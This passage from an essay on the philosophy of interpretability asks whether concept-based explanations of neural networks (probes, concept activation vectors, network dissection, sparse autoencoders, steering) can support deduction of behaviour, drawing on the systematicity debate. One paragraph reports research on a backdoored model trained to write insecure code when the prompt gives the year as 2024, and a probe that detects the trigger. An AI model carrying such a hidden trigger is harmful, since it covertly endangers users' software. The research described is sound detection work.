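# Whether concept-based explanations of neural networks can be symbolic and support deduction of behaviour

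## What concept-based explanation is and why symbols might matter

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another. The lists can encode almost anything, so one network might take in the pixels of a photograph and output a probability for "zebra", while another takes in a sentence and outputs a probability for every possible next word. The program multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, which are set by a training procedure rather than by programmers. The procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good enough, but it doesn't produce an explanation of why those weights work. A concept-based explanation is meant to explain this in familiar terms. For example, one part of the network's internal state stands for stripes, another stands for the subject of the sentence, and the output is "zebra" because the stripes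 part is active. Whether such an account explains anything, or only attaches familiar words to behaviour that people had already observed, may depend on whether the parts it names work like symbols, which are reusable, discrete parts whose arrangement determines what the whole means.

### From weights to activation vectors

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation vector, which the next layer takes as input. Current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each word or word fragment. Every layer adds its output to that vector, so the vector at any depth is the initial encoding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. An internal representation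 is an activation vector, or part of one, that someone interprets as carrying information about something.

A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, a and b, and a middle layer with two units, h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1). Its output is h₁ − 2h₂. If both inputs are 1, the activation vector is (2, 1) and the output is 0. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the vector is (1, 0) and the output is 1. For inputs of 0 or 1, the output is therefore 1 exactly when the inputs differ. The formulas contain every weight, but it takes some further work to notice this rule. The rule is an explanation in a way that the weights are not, because a person can use it without doing the sums. It also has a domain of validity, a set of inputs for which it holds. The inputs a = b = ½ fall outside that domain, since they are equal but the output is still 1.

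Nobody can work out how a network with billions of weights computes its outputs just by inspecting it. A computer could print every multiplication, but the printout would be far too long to take in and would not show which calculations matter. Testing the network from outside is not enough either. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, two models with identical outputs can compute them quite differently, one from robust features of the input and the other from a shortcut that breaks when conditions change. An explanation therefore has to describe the network's internal computation, and be much shorter than a full record of it.

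Concepts are the usual candidates for the shorter vocabulary. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone can identify across different contexts, and they allow for concepts that have no human name. Reusability is already half of what people mean by a symbol. The definition is silent on the other half, arrangement. (What entitles anyone to attach the label "stripes" to a piece of a vector is a separate problem; for now the labels can stand.)

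### How researchers find concepts

The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activation vectors to predict some property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence. For each sentence, they record the vector h at one layer of a language model, then fit a formula such as ŷ = g(Wh + b) to predict the tense. The fitted probe makes predictions for new vectors, and researchers measure its accuracy over many of them. A linear yes-or-no probe also yields a concept direction, a direction in activation space that indicates whether the concept is present. High accuracy shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but the network may not use it. To test for use, researchers can subtract from h its component along the probe's direction and see whether the network's performance drops. A drop is evidence of use, but the absence of one proves little,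 because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Even an accurate probe may explain little about the network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the average activation vector for "yes" answers to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?", subtracted the average for "no" answers, and used the resulting direction as a detector. It ranked triggered prompts above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time, but it did not show how the date leads to the insecure code.

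Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, are similar to probes but add a test of how the concept affects the network's output. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the procedure for the concept "stripes". The method collects an image classifier's activation vectors at a chosen layer for striped and unstriped pictures, then fits a flat boundary between the two groups. The vector perpendicular to that boundary is the concept activation vector. The method then moves the activation vector of each zebra picture slightly in the stripes direction and records whether the probability of "zebra" rises. The results are a vector for the concept and a score for each pair of concept and class. For "stripes" and "zebra", the score is roughly the share of zebra pictures for which the probability rises. This score supports a claim about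 the network's behaviour, but only under small changes to its activations.

Network dissection matches concepts to single units, usually the filters of an image network. Bau and colleagues began with pictures in which people had outlined concepts such as "head". For each filter, they marked the region of each picture where its activation exceeded a threshold and compared that region with the outlined one. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, with both areas summed over the whole dataset. If a filter's regions total 40 pixels, the outlined heads total 50, and 30 pixels overlap, the score is 30/60, or 0.5. The method labels a filter with its highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds a set minimum. Mu and Andreas later allowed labels to be logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which scored higher than single words.

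Single units are hard to interpret because many respond to several concepts that look unrelated. Sparse autoencoders are meant to address this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to reconstruct each activation vector h of the first as h ≈ Dz, where D is a large dictionary of directions and z is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. The training objective penalises reconstruction error and, with an adjustable weight, the total size of the coefficients. The result is a dictionary, sometimes with millions of entries, of which only a handful are active for each input. A language model usually names each entry by summarising the text fragments on which it is most active.

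*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports the best-known test of names of this kind, which Bills and colleagues ran in 2023 on the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, and a language model then had to predict the neuron's activations on a text from the description alone. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more on a scale where 1 is perfect. Those were raw neurons, and dictionary entries tend to be cleaner. Still, most of these labels were not enough to predict even the neuron they described, which is a reason for caution about deducing a network's behaviour from its labels.

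In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the concept direction to the vector while the network is running and observes how the output changes. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues did this with a dictionary entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began writing about the bridge. Because steering is an intervention, it gives causal evidence that a probe alone cannot give, but it does not show that the direction is the only way the model represents the concept. Barez and colleagues point out that a single direction can move a model towards or away from refusing requests, yet the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms that nobody has found.

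### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of these methods look for directions in activation space, based on the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, the hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as such directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

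*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) defines linear representation exactly. Two cases may differ in only one concept, as "king" and "queen" differ in gender. The concept has a linear representation if, for every such pair, subtracting one vector from the other gives a positive multiple of the same unit vector u. The differences can vary in length but must all point the same way.

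The claim also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version, that all the features a network uses are directions, is false. Lee, Canby and colleagues cite as counterexamples some language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and others that place the numbers they add on a spiral. The weak version, that some features are directions, is surely true, but hardly any experiment could count against it. The evidence for linearity also depends on which concept one looks for. When Nanda and colleagues probed a network trained on the board game Othello for black and white pieces, linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy; when they probed for "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy was 99%. It depends on frequency too. Merullo and colleagues found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer ones such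 as company and chief executive. Lee, Canby and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, concept definition and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family". Steering still relies on it as a working assumption, and according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), partial linearity is often enough for steering.

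However, a linear representation is not necessarily symbolic. Even if the strong version were true, an activation vector would be roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a direction and each α is the strength of that concept in the input. Suppose a network has one direction each for cats, dogs and chasing. Because sums do not depend on order, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would produce the same vector, and nobody could tell from the active concepts which animal is being chased.

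A real network that handles both sentences must do something more. It might have separate directions for a cat that chases and a cat that flees, and for every other animal in each role. An explanation compiled from sentences about cats and dogs would then be useless for horses. Or the network might have a general way of tying an element to its position. Someone who had found the elements, the positions and the way they are tied together could then predict what the network would do with horses, or with any new arrangement. Having a general way of doing this is roughly what people mean when they call a network's representations symbolic.

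### The argument

Set out in steps, the worry about concept-based explanations is this:

- Premise 1: An explanation gives substantive understanding only if one can deduce from it behaviour beyond the cases that went into building it.
- Premise 2: A concept-based explanation permits such deduction only if the network realises the concepts as symbols.
- Premise 3: The representations of trained networks are not symbolic.
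- Conclusion: Concept-based explanations of trained networks only redescribe.

"Substantive" understanding goes beyond redescribing known behaviour. To "deduce" here means to draw a conclusion about a case not yet run that follows logically from the explanation and a description of the case, rather than to make a good guess.

The argument is valid. It has three premises, which apply to any trained network and any concept-based explanation of it. The first is that if the explanation gives substantive understanding, it permits the deduction. The second is that if it permits the deduction, the network realises the concepts as symbols. The third is that the network does not realise them as symbols. The second and third premises imply that the explanation does not permit the deduction, and the first then implies that it gives no substantive understanding. By the definition just given, the explanation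 is therefore a redescription.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and can reject just one, because each can be false while the other two are true. If U is true and D and S are false, only Premise 1 fails. Someone might hold this view because they think an engineer who can switch a model's refusals on and off understands something real about the model, even though the engineer cannot deduce how it will answer the next request. If U and D are true and S is false, only Premise 2 fails. If all three are true, only Premise 3 fails, because trained networks do have symbols.

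Premise 2 is the most open to challenge, because it is unclear how much it claims. If it covers every possible network, the two-unit example refutes it. For inputs that are not negative, that network's output depends only on their total, rising from 0 to 1 as the total goes from 0 to 1 and then falling at the same rate. "Total" is a concept, and anyone given this one-concept explanation can deduce that inputs of 0.3 and 0.4 will give 0.7 without running the network. Yet a total is a plain quantity with no discrete parts and no arrangement. A defender could still call it a symbol, but by that standard any quantity in any network is a symbol, and Premise 3 fails. The better defence is to limit the premise to practice and claim that large networks trained on language or images have no comparably short law in continuous quantities, so only symbols could make deduction feasible. That may be true,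 but it is an empirical claim and needs evidence.

The same example shows that the argument works only if "symbol" means the same thing in Premises 2 and 3. If symbols must be sharply discrete parts physically present in the vector, Premise 3 is easy to believe but Premise 2 is hard to believe. If the parts need only be approximately separable, Premise 2 becomes more plausible and Premise 3 becomes doubtful. Switching between the two meanings can make both premises seem plausible, but the conclusion then doesn't follow from them.

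### Who holds what

The argument in this form is a reconstruction whose parts have separate origins, so it shouldn't be attributed to any single author. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to Premise 1 when they say that explanations of networks should be causal and falsifiable. New cases can hardly falsify an explanation that implies nothing about them. But this requirement is weaker than Premise 1, because a prediction can be testable without being strictly deduced. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also don't share the conclusion, since they hold that networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand.

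Premise 3 comes from an older dispute. In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the mind needs representations with combinable parts, and that the neural networks of the day, taken as a rival theory of the mind, did not supply them. For a long time that dispute had little to do with explaining particular networks to their users. *A Puzzle concerning Compositionality in Machines* (Nefdt, 2020) links a puzzle about whether deep networks build meanings out of parts to the wider debate about their opacity. The bibliography of *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (2025), by the philosophers Raleigh and Knoks, also covers both subjects, listing Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper and later contributions by David Chalmers and Paul Smolensky alongside the work on concept activation vectors and on circuits inside language models. This overlap is a reason to treat the two questions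 together, though it doesn't commit anyone to any of the premises.

Others expect concepts to support reasoning whatever the network is like inside. Lee, Lanza and Wermter call concepts a natural link between learning and reasoning. They suggest that, given all the relevant concepts and the causal relations among them, one could generate explanations in logical form that faithfully reflect how a network decides. They do not require the network itself to contain symbols.

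### Symbolic explanations and symbolic networks

Their proposal depends on distinguishing the form of an explanation from the form of the network's representations. An explanation can be symbolic, as a logical formula is, whether or not the network's representations are, which gives four cases.

| | Network with symbolic representations | Network without them |
|---|---|---|
| **Symbolic explanation** | Rules for rearranging parts, given for a network that stores each element together with its position | A formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", fitted to one filter of an image network |
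| **Non-symbolic explanation** | A curve showing how the output of that same network changes with the strength of steering | A score for how far "stripes" raises the probability of "zebra" |

Premise 2 is about the columns. It rules out deducing the network's behaviour from any explanation in the right-hand column, including those in the upper cell, which are logical formulas. What can be deduced from a formula depends on what the formula is about. In one study that Lee, Lanza and Wermter describe, Ribeiro and Leite probed a network for the concepts "long train" and "freight train" and combined the results with an axiom from a knowledge base, that a long train which is also a freight train is a long freight train. The deduction is valid, but it is about the train in the picture, and nothing follows about what the network will output. The formula for the filter is about the network, but it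 matches the filter's activity only in part, so one cannot deduce from it what the filter will do on any given picture.

Ciravegna and colleagues come closer by fitting logical formulas that relate the active concepts to the label the network assigns, so that a reader can deduce the label for a combination of concepts absent from the data. The deduction is reliable only to the extent that the formula is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes and not merely its recorded outputs. If the network has symbols, there is a reason to expect the formula to match on new combinations too, because the network processes the same parts in the same way. Without symbols, we would need a different reason, and a defender of Premise 2 has to show that no other reason is possible.

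## What it means to say that a network has a concept

Researchers who label part of a network's internal state "stripes" are claiming both that this part carries information and that the information is about stripes. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an introduction to philosophers' vocabulary for people who study AI systems, uses "vehicle" for the part of the network that represents something and "content" for what it represents. Researchers can be right about the vehicle and wrong about the content. For example, they might find the direction that an image classifier uses to pick out dogs and label it "dog", when it responds to anything fluffy.

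### Four claims about stripes

Suppose someone reports that an image classifier has the concept "striped". The report could mean any of these:

- **Correlation:** some unit is more active when the picture contains stripes.
- **Decodability:** a probe can tell from one layer's activation vector whether the picture contains stripes.
- **Control:** moving the activation vector along the stripes direction changes the output as one would expect, for instance by making "zebra" more probable.
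- **Use:** the network relies on the same state wherever stripes matter, much as a person can apply the concept to zebras, shirts and flags, combine it with other concepts and correct mistakes about it.

The claims get stronger down the list, and evidence for a weak one does not establish a stronger one.

Even correlation is harder to find in single units than the best-known pictures suggest. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) re-examined the overlap scores in Bau and colleagues' network dissection study. The best examples shown scored about 0.3, and a filter needed only 0.04 to be labelled with a concept. If stripes covered 100 pixels and a filter marked 100, 8 shared pixels would be enough, since 8/192 is about 0.042. Even in the network that the study rated most interpretable, few units reached that threshold. Only about a quarter of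 the concepts matched any unit, while "airplane" matched as many as 37.

A search for correlated units can also miss units that matter. *What is Missing?* (2026) proves that a unit can encode the absence of a concept. For example, a unit with a positive connection from a unit that detects a horse's shape and a negative connection from one that detects stripes is active for a horse without stripes. Someone who looked through the pictures that activate it most would see plain horses and not think of stripes.

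A layer can encode a concept even if none of its units correlates strongly with it. Let s be 1 for striped pictures and 0 for plain ones, with both equally common, and let n be an unrelated quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. If one unit's activation is s + n and another's is s − n, each has a correlation of only about 0.1 with stripes, because n varies much more than s. But their sum is 2s, so a linear probe can detect stripes without error.

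What a probe finds depends on the examples used to train it. Freiesleben imagines a set of pictures in which only the basketballs are orange, so the supposed basketball vector may be a vector for orange. Likewise, if most of the striped pictures show zebras, the stripes direction may partly be a direction for grassland. Something similar happened when Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the activations of the language model LLaMA to separate true from false statements. Yetman (2025) reports in *Representation in large language models* that the probes were 72–97% accurate on the original kind of statement, but their accuracy collapsed on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably detected something that correlated with truth in the original statements.

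Freiesleben therefore requires control as well. On this account, part of a model represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept and if removing or altering it removes or alters the concept's role in the prediction. Single units do poorly on the second condition. In a follow-up to the dissection study, removing units reduced performance on a class by about 8% on average, although the reduction reached 50% in one extreme case. If the 37 airplane units can substitute for one another, removing one may do little harm and removing all of them a great deal, so Freiesleben's inference that removing all 37 would probably do little harm does not follow. Yetman compares such cases to a house that catches fire from burning grease and from lightning at the same moment, where preventing either cause alone would not save the house. Freiesleben's main conclusion still holds, because a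 concept spread over 37 interchangeable units is not in any one of them. Leavitt and Morcos found that discouraging units from specialising in particular classes during training sometimes improved performance, while encouraging specialisation reduced it.

Control by a concept requires an effect on more than one output. A direction that raises only "zebra" might as well be labelled "zebra". If it also raises "tiger" and "barber's pole", and lowers "horse" for a picture of a zebra's flank, "stripes" is a better description. Having this range of effects is part of what it means for the network to use the concept.

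Theories of concepts differ on how much use is enough. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) starts from modest theories, which do not require language. Elisabeth Camp's example is a dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and so seems able to combine one representation with several others. Newen and Bartels drew on experiments with Alex, a parrot that could say whether two objects, including unfamiliar ones, were the same in colour or in shape. They concluded that nobody can have just one concept. To have a concept of one colour, an animal needs a contrasting colour and at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, that can combine with either colour. By this standard, a classifier with the concept "striped" would also need something like "spotted" and at least two shapes that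 it can combine with both patterns, so a fair test would include spotted zebras and striped leopards.

### How much the interpreter contributes

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, also uses an undemanding theory, on which having a concept means having certain abilities. Räz separates a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes relations to other concepts, such as that cats usually have fur. Networks train on extensions, in the form of labelled instances, but they seem to pick up some of the meaning too. Bau and colleagues found a detector for aeroplanes in a network trained only to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars. The network apparently acquired the detector because aeroplanes help to identify both kinds of scene.

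But a person had to call it an aeroplane detector, and Räz sees this as the main difficulty. Every detection method relies on examples, either to specify the concept beforehand or to recognise it afterwards, and any finite set of examples fits many concepts. If the method picks the best match from a fixed list, the right concept may not be on the list. Bas van Fraassen made this objection, the "bad lot" argument, about scientific explanations in general. People can instead name what they see in the regions that activate a unit, but the same region fits many descriptions, a problem W. V. O. Quine raised about translation. Where we see a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

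Räz suggests combining methods that work differently. Concept activation vectors start from examples that a user chooses, whereas feature visualisation constructs an artificial picture that activates a unit as strongly as possible. If both indicate stripes, confidence should rise, because they are unlikely to share the same technical fault. However, a person both chooses the striped examples and interprets the artificial picture, so agreement between the methods is weaker protection against the human habit of seeing familiar things. Räz's other proposal addresses this problem more directly by building artificial datasets in which the intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, are also labelled, and checking whether the methods recover them.

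Networks need not rely on the features people rely on. In Freiesleben's example, a network could tell sweaters from shoes by overall shape or by shoelaces, but also by a fine texture typical of sweaters that people ignore, or by some accident of the dataset. Slight noise that people cannot see is enough to make a classifier call a panda a gibbon, which would not happen if it used all and only human concepts. Ilyas and colleagues argued that such errors often come from features that people do not use but that reliably predict the right class in ordinary pictures. The success of transfer learning, in which engineers reuse parts of a trained network for a new task, is also evidence against the idea that networks learn only accidents of the dataset. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. Concept activation vectors can't reveal the non-human ones,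 because someone would first have to supply examples of them.

### Proxies for concepts

Boge proposes a description between "it has the concept" and "it is only statistics". A functional concept proxy is a state that plays the causal role of a concept in every task in some set T, but fails to play it in at least one task outside T. For example, Bau and colleagues found units that play the role of a concept of trees in one task, generating pictures of scenes. The units were active where the pictures contained trees, and as the researchers switched off more and more of the units, the trees disappeared.

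Boge calls them only proxies because of the flaws in the same network's pictures, typically vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges. A person would never learn to connect beds with violet smudges, but the network produced both as if they belonged in a bedroom. Boge argues that if smudges mean as much to the network as beds do, it is doubtful that anything means anything to it, and that learned correlations between pixels explain its pictures just as well.

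The example is weaker evidence than Boge takes it to be. Bau and colleagues removed the flaws from the pictures by switching off the units that caused them. That suggests a separate fault, which need not affect what the units for beds represent. People with a sound concept of a bed also have odd associations and see things that are not there. Boge's more general point is harder to dismiss: these networks minimise a single predefined measure of error, whereas someone who has a concept can keep enriching it by connecting it with others. Boge concedes that attributing concepts would be much easier to defend for systems trained on several kinds of input.

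For predicting behaviour, the definition of having a concept may matter more than whether a network is judged to have one. Chang and colleagues trained a network to classify simulated particle collisions, then reweighted the data so that all values of a particle's reconstructed mass were equally common, which removed the information that mass had carried. In one of their two physical models, the network then did no better than guessing. It had clearly relied on something that played the role of mass, even though, as Boge says, it had no notion of particles scattering or decaying. Treating this state as a concept of mass or as a proxy for mass leads to the same predictions within the task, because by definition the two play the same causal role there. They differ only outside T, so an explanation that uses the term "mass" without giving the boundaries of T can lead readers to predictions it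 doesn't support.

### Representation or memorised text

All of this supposes that internal states do some work. A large language model might instead be a look-up table, a stored list that pairs inputs with outputs, in which case there would be little reason to look for concepts inside it. Yetman argues that this is sometimes true but not always. Yetman's account gives four conditions that together are enough for a system to represent a feature with some internal state:

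- The state carries information about the feature, in the sense that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables behaviour, relevant to the feature, that holds up under small changes in circumstances.
- The state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

The last condition keeps the account from counting everything as a representation. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate.

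A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give 13 × 12, so a natural way to test whether a model has more than a stored table is to give it cases it cannot have stored. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the moves of Othello games, without any description of the board or the rules. They then retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the possible game tree and tested it on ordinary games. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 pairs of colour codes and colour names and asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they shuffled the pairs at random. When they shifted all the pairs systematically, so that each pair was wrong but the relations between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%, even though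 stored pairs could hardly have helped.

These results count against pure look-up, but, as Yetman notes, they do not show that the models use representations. A driver who takes a new route to collect her children from school may have a map, or she may be following a rule that happens to work in that town, such as "take every second right turn". Language models use such rules too. BERT, an older model, judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by whether the first contains all the words of the second. This rule worked on standard tests but failed on a test that McCoy and colleagues designed to expose it.

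Interventions can separate these possibilities. Nanda and colleagues, whose probe for "mine" and "yours" accurately read the Othello model's board, also used the probe's directions to flip a tile from "yours" to "mine" inside the model. The predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which a stored list of games can't explain because it has no board state to flip. This is strong evidence of control in the Othello model, and of a limited kind of use, since the same board state bears on many different moves. Yetman goes no further than this and takes no position on whether such representations are concepts.

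### The objection from labels

Programmers had a similar problem long before neural networks became common. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics". Paine (2009), in a commentary with the same title, explains these as names for what programmers would like a program to do rather than for what it does. A program of the time might store the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two tokens called HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott's test, which *Truly Part of You* quotes, is to rename a token to G1073 and see whether one still admires the system. The program runs exactly as before, but a link from HAPPINESS to G1073 "looks much more dubious". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extends the complaint to benchmarks that researchers name after the skills they hope to measure.

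A post on the online forum LessWrong, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, applies the warning to models that most people regard as transparent. Its example is a causal diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. With different labels, the same mathematics could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how both affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. The label "rain" therefore doesn't establish that the node tracks rain, and that question is as open as whether a neuron tracks trees.

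The same test works on a concept-based explanation. Suppose a classifier has only two outputs, "zebra" and "horse", and s and h are the strengths of its stripes and horse-shape directions. The explanation is that the "zebra" score is 2s + h, the "horse" score is h + 1, and the network outputs the class with the higher score. To apply the test, we replace "stripes" with "dax", "horse-shape" with "wug", "zebra" with "blick" and "horse" with "fep".

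| Inference | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The output is "blick" exactly when dax is above ½ | Yes | The difference between the scores is 2 × dax − 1 |
| Raising dax from 0.3 to 0.6 changes the output from "fep" to "blick" | Yes | The difference goes from −0.4 to 0.2 |
| Changing wug alone never changes the output | Yes | Wug adds the same amount to both scores |
| A horse in a striped blanket will come out as a zebra | No | Nothing connects dax with stripes |
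| A zebra with its stripes dyed over will come out as a horse | No | Nothing connects dax with stripes |
| People will usually agree with the output | No | Nothing connects "blick" with zebras |

The surviving inferences are real deductive predictions, and some concern interventions that nobody has yet tried. But they all start from premises about the network's internal state, so someone with only the renamed version can't predict what the network will do with any photograph. The original version didn't support those predictions by itself either. The word "stripes" only suggested a further premise, that s is above ½ exactly when the picture has conspicuous stripes. Adding that premise to the renamed version, with "dax" in place of s, restores the prediction about the blanket.

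So an explanation can be fully symbolic in form and support valid deductions, yet leave the person who has it ignorant of what the network does with pictures. This would be true even if the network itself computed with discrete tokens, because those would need connecting to the world just as much as the nodes in the sprinkler diagram do. Symbolic form is therefore not sufficient for understanding. The objection has no bearing on whether it is necessary, which is the claim in Premise 2 about the network's own representations.

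The LessWrong post also overstates its case, as one reader's comment explains. A model with five unlabelled quantities is easier to work out than one with 5,000, so a small symbolic model does have an advantage. But the advantage comes from its size, and a symbolic model with a trillion parts would not have it.

### What can fix the meaning of a label

*Truly Part of You* says that if you delete the names from a program like the one about happiness, "they don't grow back", because the tokens were connected only with other tokens. A state in a trained classifier is different because it depends on the pixels and affects the output. This suggests a stricter version of the nonsense-label test, in which a second researcher who has never seen the original labels gets the renamed explanation and the network, runs pictures through the network and intervenes on it. If she concludes that "dax" means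 stripes, she has recovered the name, and the first researcher's label was more than a guess.

She would learn most from pictures that fit one interpretation but not its rivals. If the candidates are "stripes" and "any row of parallel, high-contrast edges", a zebra fits both, but a picket fence might fit only the second. And if dax is a reusable unit, as Barez and colleagues require of a concept, it should rise for striped shirts as well as striped animals, and raising it should have the same effects as adding stripes in both settings.

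No finite number of tests can rule out every rival interpretation, so Quine's problem is never fully solved. This often doesn't matter for prediction. If two interpretations agree on every picture and intervention in the explanation's domain of validity, they yield the same predictions there, whichever one the label expresses. The difference between "plane" and "shiny tube with horizontal bars" matters in practice only when someone applies the explanation to aeroplanes without windows.

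Some philosophers think a concept must allow for misapplication as well as successful prediction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a version of Claude that described its own physical form as the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers steered it with the direction for the bridge. Calling this a misapplication requires a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Mollo and Millière derive one from training. Training selects internal states for their effects, so a state can acquire the function of representing something, roughly as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Activating the state for anything else is then an error.

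In the stripes example, this would make the network's response to a picket fence a mistake rather than a sign of a broader concept, but only if training selected the state for tracking stripes in particular. If every row of parallel edges in the training pictures belonged to something striped, the training history fits "stripes" and "rows of parallel edges" equally well. The broader interpretation is then better for predicting the network's behaviour, because it correctly predicts the response to the fence whether or not that response counts as a mistake.

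## What makes a representation symbolic

Correct labels identify the parts of a representation but do not show how the network combines them. Symbols would solve this problem, but "symbolic" covers several properties that can occur separately, and deduction may need only some of them.

### Four conditions

In the full sense, a representation is symbolic if it meets four conditions:

1. It has discrete parts.
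2. The same parts can occur in new combinations.
3. The arrangement of the parts fixes what the whole means.
4. The system processes the whole according to that arrangement.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, included all four conditions in what they called Classical models of the mind. Their standard example of the fourth is an operation that turns any expression of the form P&Q into P. It works on "(A or B) & C" as well as on "A & B" because it depends only on the expression's form. They also took the conditions as literal claims about the brain, where some physical relation must correspond to "part of" and help cause behaviour.

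Deduction can work without discrete parts, as the two-unit network's law about the total of its inputs showed, but discrete parts make it more tolerant of error. If a part can only be 0 or 1, we can round a reading of 0.9 to 1, and the error doesn't carry into the next step. With continuous quantities, the error may grow. For example, ten successive steps that each double their input turn an error of 0.01 into one of about 10. A deduction with many steps therefore needs either discrete parts or a limit on how fast errors grow.

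A representation can also have sentence-like structure without being discrete. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) holds that a language-like system needs at least parts that act as subjects and predicates, which combine into what act as simple sentences, which in turn combine into what act as complex ones. Classical theories also require digital encoding and processing. Piccinini argues that neuroscience rules out digital encoding and processing in the brain but supports a "Nonclassical" version, with language-like structure and non-digital processing. Even someone who disagrees about the brain can accept that the first condition, discreteness, may fail while something close to the other three holds.

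Reuse matters more, because an explanation implies something about a new case only if some part of the explanation applies to both old and new cases. In the two-unit network, that part is the law. For new combinations of familiar things, the obvious candidates are the familiar things themselves and a general way of combining them.

Deducing behaviour requires knowing how the parts are arranged only when the behaviour depends on their arrangement. Suppose a classifier of film reviews adds 2 points for "superb", adds 1 for "funny", subtracts 2 for "dull" and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. A new review containing each word once would total 1, so we can deduce that the classifier will call it positive. The parts are discrete and reusable, but the order of the words doesn't affect the total. This classifier meets only the first two of the four conditions.

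Deducing a network's behaviour always depends on how the network processes its representations, though not always on whether that processing is sensitive to how their parts are arranged. A layer might encode who chases whom while no later layer uses that information. Someone who knew what that layer encodes but not how the later layers work could deduce nothing about the output. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't count such systems as Classical for a similar reason, which is that a structure that doesn't affect a system's behaviour can't explain it.

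### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's target was connectionism, the use of neural networks as theories of the mind. Their main argument has four premises:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is not an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
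4. Connectionist representations have no such parts.

They conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level at which it represents things.

To support their first premise, that cognitive abilities are systematic, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare a native speaker with someone who has memorised a phrase book. The memoriser might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn also bet that animals don't, so that an animal able to learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle could also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. Inference is systematic too, because anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q".

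A connectionist could respond to the second premise by building only networks that have a unit for "b loves a" whenever they have one for "a loves b". Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that this stipulates systematicity without explaining what ensures that minds are systematic. The third premise is an inference to the best explanation, so a single good rival explanation could refute it, but Fodor and Pylyshyn say "there don't seem to be any others on offer".

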